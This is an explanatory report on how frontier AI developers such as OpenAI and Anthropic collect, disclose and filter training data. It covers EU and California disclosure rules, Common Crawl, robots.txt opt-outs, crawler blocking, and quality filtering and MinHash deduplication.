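# How training data for frontier AI models is obtained and checked, and where it could be tampered with

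## What data goes into a frontier model, and how do outsiders know?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2026. To train one, a developer gathers a very large body of text, images and other material, called the training data, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's output fits that material. The languages the model handles well, the subjects it covers and many of the errors it repeats depend on what the developer included in the training data and what it removed.

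Developers treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret, and for years outsiders learned about them mostly from a paragraph or two in official documents, from lawsuits and from the press. Two laws have partly changed that. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and a California law, AB 2013, has a similar requirement. The European summaries are the best place to start because every company has to sort its data under the same headings, although the companies have given few names and numbers.

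### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log p over the whole collection, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Pretraining can use almost any text, in enormous amounts, because the right answer is already in the text and no person has to mark it.

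OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. At 100,000 tokens per book, the text alone equals at least 100 million books. OpenAI also reports more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly in the form of transcripts and captions, while Anthropic marks audio and video as not applicable. Each of these figures is the top range on a form and has no upper limit, so the true amounts could be several times larger. The figures cover all of training and are not broken down by stage.

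A model that has only gone through pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using smaller and more carefully chosen data. People write demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. They also compare two or more answers and record which is better. A developer can use these preferences to train a second model to predict human judgements, then use its predictions as a score that reinforces the better answers. In other cases the score comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, or from a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or program where the model attempts a task and software grades the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical document that accompanied the release, describes the aim of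 this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits "Claude's constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have.

Neither company says how much data it used for post-training. Secrecy may partly explain this, but token counts are also a poor measure of post-training data. In a training environment, the developer supplies only the tasks and the scoring, and the model generates the text of its own attempts, so a small set of tasks can produce a lot of training text.

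The data for both stages comes from six main types of source. Developers collect pages from the public web with crawlers, programs that download pages by following links. They download ready-made public datasets, the best known of which is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. They license archives and images from rights holders. They pay experts and other people to produce data, often through data vendors, companies that recruit these workers. They keep some of their users' conversations with their products. They also produce synthetic data, which AI models write or rewrite for training.

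These classes overlap. The same newspaper article can reach a model through the developer's own crawler, Common Crawl and a licence, and a synthetic exercise may be based on a web page. Printed books that a developer buys and scans don't fit neatly into any of the six.

### What the European rules demand

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the training content of any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, including free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary and instructions for completing it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, has been able to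 enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A summary must cover every stage of training, but the Commission set a different level of detail for each kind of source. It requires the most detail for public datasets. A developer must name and link each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public-dataset material it used in that medium. For example, a company that used 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name every text dataset above 150 billion tokens. For pages it crawled itself, a company must identify its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies may list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

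A developer has to disclose much less about private material. For commercially licensed data, it only has to confirm that licences exist and tick the types of media they cover. The reasoning is that the rights holders already know about the use because they are parties to the contracts. The developer must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. It must also say which of its services supplied user data and which models generated synthetic data. A final heading covers all other data, and the Commission's examples include scanned printed material and datasets that people were commissioned to label.

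The European Commission deliberately left the exact mix of sources out of the form, and it counts "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" among the secrets that the form protects. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges instead of the exact figures the group had proposed for the size and composition of datasets. Even a developer that filled in every field would not have to reveal what share of its training data came from books, forums or paid experts, or how much text its quality filters removed.

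### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI each name only one public dataset, Common Crawl. It has many dated releases, and neither company says which ones it used or how much of the data. Anthropic also mentions specialised datasets "available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace" but doesn't name them. OpenAI lists types of data: reference material, scientific and technical content, source code, images with captions, and speech. Common Crawl may be so large that no other dataset passes the 3% threshold, in which case naming it alone would satisfy that part of the rule. The missing release dates are harder to excuse, because without them nobody can look up which pages the archive held.

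**Crawled sites.** OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period from about 2018 to December 2025. Anthropic names ClaudeBot and gives March 2024 to July 2026. The form calls for domain names, but both companies give categories instead. OpenAI lists academic, patent and technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites, and says these include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

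The Commission's own drafting gives the companies a partial excuse. Its notice describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form", while the field on the form calls for a list and gives "example.com" as the pattern. The legal news service MLex noticed the problem early, in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. Still, the drafters cannot have meant a list of endings such as .com, because the form explicitly calls for the part of the name before the ending too.

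**Licensed data.** Anthropic says it has licensed text and images, and the rules don't require more detail. Instead of answering yes or no, OpenAI added a third box, "Other". It explained that its broad partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to unpublished archives and metadata, or both. It also said it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data. This wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI thinks it has bought a licence to train on anything. Outsiders have to use other sources to find out who the partners are and how much they are paid.

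**Other private data.** Anthropic and OpenAI both confirm that they obtained other private datasets from third parties. Anthropic says only that they cover "diverse domains and content types", and OpenAI's description is hardly longer. The Commission suggests that developers indicate whether this material contains personal, copyrighted or machine-generated content, and in which languages, but neither company does. This part of both documents gives the least information about where data came from and who handled it.

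**User conversations.** The form asks whether a company trained on interactions with the AI model and whether it trained on data from its other services. Anthropic answers yes to both. It uses chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback, such as a thumbs-up, or otherwise chooses to allow it. It may also use data derived from its own employees' work with unreleased models, a source that OpenAI does not mention. OpenAI answers no to the first question and yes to the second, and names ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as services whose conversations may enter training, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. These answers look odd together, since people use ChatGPT to talk to OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have read "the AI model" as only GPT-5.5, which had no public users while it was in training. Neither company reports how many conversations it used, what share of users took part,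 or whether the text was used in pretraining or post-training.

**Synthetic data.** OpenAI says it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4 and other, unnamed "internal and third-party models". It says the data fills gaps in subjects, languages and formats where training data is scarce, and provides examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other skills. Anthropic lists only the kinds of model it used (speech-to-text, language, and combined vision and language) and some of its own models that are not on the market. Neither document states amounts. The form exempts AI models that only clean or enrich data, so a company that uses a model to add descriptions to a billion images need not report it under this heading.

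**Other sources.** OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data, and that experienced professionals produced material representing "real-world knowledge work". Anthropic's only entry here is that part of its collection comes from "acquired physical texts". It lists no commissioned human work, although the Commission's instructions assign such work to this heading. Anthropic mentions preference data in its summary's general description of text, but does not say who supplied it.

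OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published five weeks after the GPT-5.5 document, repeats the company's earlier text almost word for word. It now lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as the generators of synthetic data, and it moves the start of the crawling period from about 2018 back to about March 2013, without explanation. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either the new period includes material that somebody else gathered or the dates refer to something other than the crawler's activity. The summaries are broad descriptions by the company, and readers have no underlying record to compare them with.

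### System cards

Before the European duty took effect, the main official source was the system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, mostly about its abilities and risks. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the training-data paragraph describes "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It lists deduplication (the removal of copies and near-copies) and classification among the cleaning methods. The paragraph omits user conversations and physical texts, which Anthropic's European summary lists, so the legal duty did bring out some information that the card had not. The card also briefly covers a subject the summary does not mention, the crowd workers whom Anthropic engages through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

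The card gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, while the summary gives July 2026 as the date of the most recent data. The dates could both be correct, because data from the last weeks of post-training may teach a model how to behave without teaching it about recent events.

OpenAI's cards have been just as brief. For o3 and o4-mini, two earlier models, the company listed public internet data, data from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The passage does not mention synthetic data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades companies on openness, quotes the passage and gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of its data acquisition methods.

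### How complete are the summaries?

The companies were slow to publish. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that by December 2025, four months after the duty began, OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their new models' training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary available on 12 January 2026 and found five, none of them from a major developer.

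Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, developed a peer-reviewed method that scores a summary on 242 points, from the contact address to the list of crawled domains. The method combines scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency grade. It also grades usefulness, meaning whether a rights holder or other affected person could act on the document, based on accessibility and comprehension.

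The number of summaries grew as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that summaries typically received a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most relied on Common Crawl without saying which release. None mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The summaries were also hard to find, and the researchers found several only by following a chain of links through help pages.

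AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries in a later count, along with another 46 models for which the lab believes a summary is due but could find none. GPT-5.5 gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. The highest grades go to developers who publish their data openly, such as the Swiss AI Initiative and the French company Pleias, which gets an A+ for both. These grades show that a developer can fill in the form properly, but they are weaker evidence of how much OpenAI could reveal without too much harm to its business, because developers who publish their data have no data secrets to protect.

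The scores by heading are more informative than the overall grades. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the section on public datasets 50% for transparency and 8% for usefulness, and the section on crawled data 73% and 24%. Private datasets score 35% for transparency but 100% for usefulness, because the only usefulness test that applies there is whether a reader can understand the text, and OpenAI's vague sentence is easy to understand. The lab assessed a version dated 26 June. OpenAI has since issued one dated 29 July, but the gaps the lab found in the lists of datasets and domains remain. The assessors compare a document with a form and have no access to the training data, so they cannot tell whether a clear and complete answer is true.

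The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has legal powers and has looked a little further than the public documents. It spent two years supervising leading developers. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that there were ten of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the regulator criticised phrases such as "training data may incidentally include personal data". National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports a more troubling finding, that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their own datasets contain personal data. If so, some of the vagueness in the public documents reflects ignorance as well as secrecy, and stricter disclosure rules would fix only the secrecy.

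How strictly the EU will enforce its rules is uncertain. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the AI Office to focus first on safety and security. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the Office is already investigating compliance with the summary requirement.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

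California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems made available to the public in the state since January 2022, with exemptions for security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists them. Some have no close counterpart in the European form, such as when the developer first used each dataset and what its cleaning was meant to achieve. The point about cleaning is the closest either law comes to quality control. But the legislature did not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and no official guidance explains how to disclose enough without giving up trade secrets.

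Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in the last days of 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that forced disclosure destroys that value, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its constitutional claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group on the other side, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret. That objection is stronger against hiding the sources than against hiding the selection and proportions, which are the developer's own work.

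In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. His decision concerned only emergency relief and left the law's constitutionality open (Loring, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting greater transparency in July (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*), and CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of the year. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly the judges scrutinise compelled disclosure, and according to Lawfare, their choice may affect how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

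Even if California won, it would still be unclear whether such documents help anyone. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a Stanford group including Caroline Meinhardt, Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho argues that current policies often miss their aims because their designers took too little account of research on effective disclosure.

### What other evidence is worth

The official summaries leave out most names and nearly all amounts, so outsiders have to get these from other sources, some much more reliable than others.

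Court records are the best evidence of what a particular company did. Witnesses testify under oath, opponents can demand internal documents, and judges make findings that the company cannot reword. A complaint on its own is weaker, since it contains only one side's allegations. Reddit's 2025 lawsuit, for example, shows only that Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summary names no sites, so it neither confirms nor refutes the accusation. The coverage of court records is also haphazard, since they include only companies that somebody sued and material that somebody owned, and they often appear years after the training.

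Open datasets come next, and they are better evidence of method than court records. Anyone can download one, count its duplicates, rerun its filters and train a model on the result. Open datasets can't establish that a closed developer works the same way, but Common Crawl provides a direct link because OpenAI and Anthropic both confirm that they use it. Any flaw in that archive is therefore in their raw material too, whatever their filters do with it afterwards.

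Company accounts rank third as evidence. Developers and data vendors know the facts best, but they choose what to disclose, and outsiders can seldom check it. A technical paper that describes a procedure and gives numbers deserves far more weight than a sales page. The European summaries are among the more reliable company accounts because a false one can bring a fine, although the AI Office does not verify them work by work.

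Press reports from unnamed sources rank last as evidence. They are often the only evidence on prices, contract terms and the internal affairs of data vendors, and they become considerably stronger when a second outlet has its own sources or the company confirms the figure. A figure from a single anonymous report is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

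## How is text collected from the public web?

OpenAI and Anthropic both get web text by downloading Common Crawl's archive and by running their own crawlers. Their crawlers work in much the same way as Common Crawl's, but Common Crawl's process is easier to follow because the organisation publishes its files.

### From a website to a stored archive

A crawler starts with a list of addresses. It requests a page, saves the server's reply and adds the page's links to the list. Common Crawl also stores the links as metadata and uses them to build maps of the web, according to Search Engine World's *What is the Common Crawl Database*. The map for June to August 2026, announced on Common Crawl's blog, contains 235 million hosts and 3.1 billion links between them. A host is a site or a part of one with its own address, such as blog.example.com. The August crawl captured pages from only 40.2 million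 hosts, so following links finds many more hosts than a single crawl visits.

A well-behaved crawler first fetches a site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner states what crawlers may visit. If the file doesn't forbid the page, the crawler requests it and Common Crawl stores the reply in three forms. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) give the compressed sizes as 85 tebibytes (about 1.1 trillion bytes each) of raw files as the servers sent them, 14 of metadata and 6 of plain text that software extracted from the pages. A developer can use this text or extract its own from the raw files. Common Crawl cuts off any file after 5 mebibytes (about 5 million bytes). Before March 2025 the limit was one mebibyte, so older releases contain more long documents that are cut short.

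An index then records each page's host, language, file type, download status and position in the archive. Anyone can search a copy of the index on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which releases they used.

Crawlers revisit the same pages. About 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August release had addresses Common Crawl had never visited before, so roughly two thirds were repeat visits. A developer who combines several releases therefore gets many copies of the same page, some changed between visits, and has to remove the extra copies later.

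### Common Crawl and the developers' own crawlers

The Common Crawl Foundation publishes a new release about once a month, and recent releases have been smaller. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. The August 2026 release had 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. The announcements don't give a cause for the drop. A steady increase in site owners' restrictions would not fit the timing well, because most of the drop had happened by December 2025 and monthly totals have since moved between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages.

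The August release averages about 53 pages per host. That would be a small sample of a newspaper with a million articles, which is one reason for a developer to run its own crawler. The developer can also choose which sites to visit in depth, return to them more often and fetch in full the files that Common Crawl truncates. In a position paper for a 2024 workshop on AI crawling, OpenAI said it wants its models to learn from as many languages, cultures, subjects and industries as possible.

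OpenAI and Anthropic each divide the work among several crawlers. GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data, OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot build search indexes, and ChatGPT-User and Claude-User fetch pages needed to answer a user's question. However, if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

### Images, audio and video

A web page usually contains only the address of an image, so a crawler has to download the image separately. The useful training material is often the image together with the words around it. OpenAI reports that it crawls images along with captions and "alt text", the short descriptions that site owners write for people who can't see the image. OpenAI uses audio and video partly as transcripts, so a two-hour lecture can enter training as roughly 15,000 words, including any mistakes the transcription software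 made.

Image owners can also use labels inside the image file to state whether they permit data mining, as IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes. A robots.txt file covers only one host, so a photograph copied to another site falls under that site's file, but the labels stay with the copy. The labels only help if the sites that handle the image leave them in place and the developer's software reads them.

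### What robots.txt can express

A robots.txt file consists of rules addressed to crawlers by name. This one asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from everything except a folder of press releases:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A robots.txt file is a request. It can't identify or block visitors, and a scraper that uses a false name can ignore it. It also affects only future collection, so content already in training sets stays there, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

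Anthropic says its three crawlers obey robots.txt, respect requests to slow down, and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs. It discourages site owners from blocking its IP addresses instead, because a blocked crawler can't read the opt-out in robots.txt. OpenAI says GPTBot obeys robots.txt and isn't designed to bypass CAPTCHAs, paywalls, or password protection. It makes no such promise for ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that had placed ChatGPT-User under robots.txt.

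OpenAI says it also takes steps to apply rules against GPTBot to public web datasets, where those rules are available. Without this, a site that blocked GPTBot but allowed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, would still end up in OpenAI's data through Common Crawl's archive.

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary in most places, but the file has some legal force in the European Union. EU copyright law allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, recognises robots.txt as a way to opt out.

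Writing a separate rule for every company is tedious, and new crawlers keep appearing. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic said they would honour one shared rule that refuses AI training. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* traces the rule to a proposal that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The rule covers how content may be used, but doesn't stop a crawler from fetching it. An existing rule that bars every crawler doesn't count as a refusal of AI training, so each site owner who wants to refuse has to add the new one.

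Anthropic began recognising the rule that day and is extending it across its services. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, while OpenAI has given no date beyond "the coming months". TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF and that OpenAI's phrase, "foundational generative AI training", sounds narrower than the draft's definition. Existing rules can also override the new one, so a site with an older rule admitting ClaudeBot remains open to it regardless of the shared rule.

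### How many sites restrict crawlers?

Websites began restricting OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in their robots.txt files almost as soon as OpenAI published instructions for blocking it in August 2023. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured the effect on training data by examining the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that feed widely used open datasets. In one year, robots.txt rules restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, a dataset built from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. This gap matters because crawlers read robots.txt automatically, while someone has to interpret terms of service.

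Most sites still have no such rules, according to the newest counts. In September 2026, specification.website reported that 13% of 668,523 sites in the HTTP Archive, a public record of how websites are built, had rules naming AI crawlers, though some of those rules may let the crawlers in. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training and under 1% block search. The share is somewhat higher among popular sites. Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, read the files of 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular sites in 2026 and found that 20.3% block at least one AI crawler. They most often block CCBot (16.3%), followed by GPTBot (15.8%).

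*Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary by Daniliants, reports that a year earlier Cloudflare had found GPTBot barred in only 7.8% of the robots.txt files on leading sites. But Cloudflare found a robots.txt file on only 37% of the top 10,000 domains, and Thunderbit's sample covers about twice as many. The two must have used different lists or counting methods, which could account for part of the apparent doubling, so their figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

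### Blocking and payment

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so unlike robots.txt, it can refuse a request before it reaches the site. The company has offered a one-click block on AI crawlers since July 2024. Daniliants reports that more than a million customers switched it on and that traffic from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell by 71% over a year.

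Cloudflare went further in July 2026 with a new default, effective from 15 September, under which newly added sites refuse training crawlers on pages with advertisements (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*, 2026). It also planned to treat Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers as training crawlers, since each gathers pages for both search and training. A site that refused training would then have disappeared from search results.

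By September Cloudflare had added a less strict setting. Rijo explains that it blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but admits the three search crawlers, using robots.txt to ask their operators not to train on what they fetch. Site owners who want to block Google, rather than just ask it not to train, have to give up its search traffic. In Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, Cloudflare claims that the largest search engine can reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies. Cloudflare sells the controls, so its estimate needs independent confirmation, but the advantage itself follows from how the crawlers work.

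Attempts to charge for crawling have made less progress. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl, which let a site charge a fee for each visit. A year later it replaced the scheme with Pay Per Use, which pays a site when its content appears in a chatbot's answer. The new scheme no longer charges for training, and Cloudflare named only two participating companies, Ceramic.AI and You.com. Really Simple Licensing, a standard mentioned in Infobae's *Los sitios web podrán prohibir en un solo paso* (2026), also lets sites charge crawlers. The four companies' October announcement covers permission to train but contains no price. Where AI developers do pay for text, they mostly use private contracts.

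### The dispute over access

Site owners' first objection is that AI companies send them far fewer visitors per page copied than search engines do. According to Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, again as summarized by Daniliants, Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI crawled 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000.

Publishers also complain that scrapers evade their defenses. Matt Rogerson, who directs global public policy at the Financial Times, says in Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping* that publishers have spent two years closing gaps in their sites' security, but that nothing yet deters people from hiring scraping services to get behind paywalls. The developers' promises don't extend to these services, because they cover only crawlers with published names. OpenAI says it accesses private datasets from third parties "in compliance with applicable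 laws", which is a weaker assurance than saying that whoever collected the data obeyed robots.txt.

Infobae reports that Meta's new business terms would let the company take content from websites linked to business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. After European publishers and regulators asked Meta to suspend the terms, it moved their start from 30 October to 20 November 2026.

Common Crawl has the strongest case for open access, because researchers and archivists use the same files as AI companies and could seldom afford to crawl billions of pages themselves. The foundation defends its work as fair use and a public good. In 2025, The Atlantic accused it of having "lied to publishers" about its activities, and the foundation called the article's claims false and misleading. It has also published a list of every legal opt-out request it has received, but the list doesn't affect copies that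 developers downloaded before the requests arrived.

### What remains in the sample

Refusals are spread very unevenly, so they change the mixture of text developers collect as well as reducing the amount. Thunderbit found that 47% of news organisations block at least one AI crawler, more than in any other sector. Among news sites, 88% of German ones do so, 80% of French ones, and no Russian ones. If a crawler started with equal amounts of German and Russian news and every refusal applied to it, it would keep about one German article for every eight Russian ones. The real distortion will be smaller, because many sites refuse only some crawlers and developers can buy licences, but it will still favour Russian news over German.

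The lost text is also mostly recent. If a newspaper closed its site to crawlers in 2024, its older articles may still be in Common Crawl's earlier releases and in developers' own stores, so a model can be trained on more of the newspaper's reporting from 2015 than from last year.

The sites that stay open to crawlers include those whose owners want AI models to learn from them. Common Crawl encourages this on its blog, where it tells businesses that being in training data is becoming as important as ranking well in search. It also offers a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site. A company promoting its products has good reason to admit every crawler, and so does anyone who hopes to influence what a model says.

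## How do developers decide which web text is good enough?

Most of what a crawler collects is poor training material, such as navigation menus, advertisements, spam and copies of pages it already has. So developers run the text through a series of filters, which discard far more than they keep. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their filters, so the best descriptions come from projects that release their methods along with their data.

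Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for later work. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face reduced 96 Common Crawl releases to 15 trillion tokens of English text, and then to a 1.3-trillion-token educational selection called FineWeb-Edu. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl from before 2023, and kept 3.8 trillion. Both teams tested their choices by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on the same tests. Hugging Face trained more than 70 such models. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer pipeline, describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely alike in their core design, so these two are a fair guide to the rest.

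### Extracting the text and identifying the language

A raw web page is mostly code, and an extraction program has to separate the article from the menus, footers and cookie notices around it. Common Crawl's ready-made plain text leaves too much of this clutter in. Li and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how the text had been extracted. They scored each model on CORE, an average of 22 tests scaled so that 0 equals random guessing and 100 equals a perfect result. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, and the models trained on the output of two open-source programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. They chose the program with the slightly lower score because it ran eight times faster than the other.

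Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in the desired language. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65, while *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, requires more than 0.5. Language filtering is one of the largest cuts in the process. An English filter kept only 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample of the DataComp-LM pool (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026).

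Developers working in other languages can reuse the general method but have to replace the parts that depend on English. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers added a check for Turkish menu and footer text and a quality filter trained for Turkish.

### Rule-based filters

The filters that need the least computation count simple features of the text, such as common words and repeated lines. One common rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of very frequent English words such as "the" and "with". Another rejects pages in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues examined, the first rule on its own left 50.4% of the tokens and the second left 45.3%. The full set of rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset whose rules DataComp-LM adopted, left 13%.

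Some filtering rules improve the data but remove too much text. The C4 dataset drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, more than any other C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that removed less, they measured more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. They tested 16 candidate rules and kept three. These rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

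Rules like these are based on ordinary prose and penalise text that looks different. A poem or a page of equations could fail all three line rules. FineWeb also adopted C4's rule against pages containing a curly bracket, a character common in many programming languages. According to FineWeb's documentation, the dataset probably contains little code.

### Finding copies

Exact copies are easy to find. Software computes a fixed-length number, called a fingerprint, from each document's text, and identical texts always have the same fingerprint. In *CuraWeb*, removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

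A single changed character produces a different fingerprint, however, so the method misses a news agency story that two newspapers printed under different headlines. FineWeb uses MinHash to catch such near-copies. MinHash first breaks each document into every overlapping five-word sequence it contains. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. If two articles have 1,000 sequences each and share 900, then *s* = 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

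Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash compares short summaries instead. A hash function assigns a practically random number to each sequence, and the software records only the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same minimum exactly when the sequence with the smallest number across both is one they share. Every sequence is equally likely to have that number, so the minimums match with probability *s*, the fraction of the distinct sequences across both documents that appear in both. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and groups the results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one band.

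The probability of a match follows in three steps. All 8 numbers in a given band agree with probability s⁸. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The probability of at least one matching band is therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity *s* | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
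| 0.85 | 98.8% |

The method catches most close copies and leaves most related pages alone, but it is unreliable in between. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which gives a much sharper boundary but needs far more computing. Hugging Face judged 14 bands of 8 good enough, and *MoganBert-TR* uses the same setup. If A matches C and B matches C, the software puts all three in one group, even if A and B don't match each other, and keeps a single document chosen at random.

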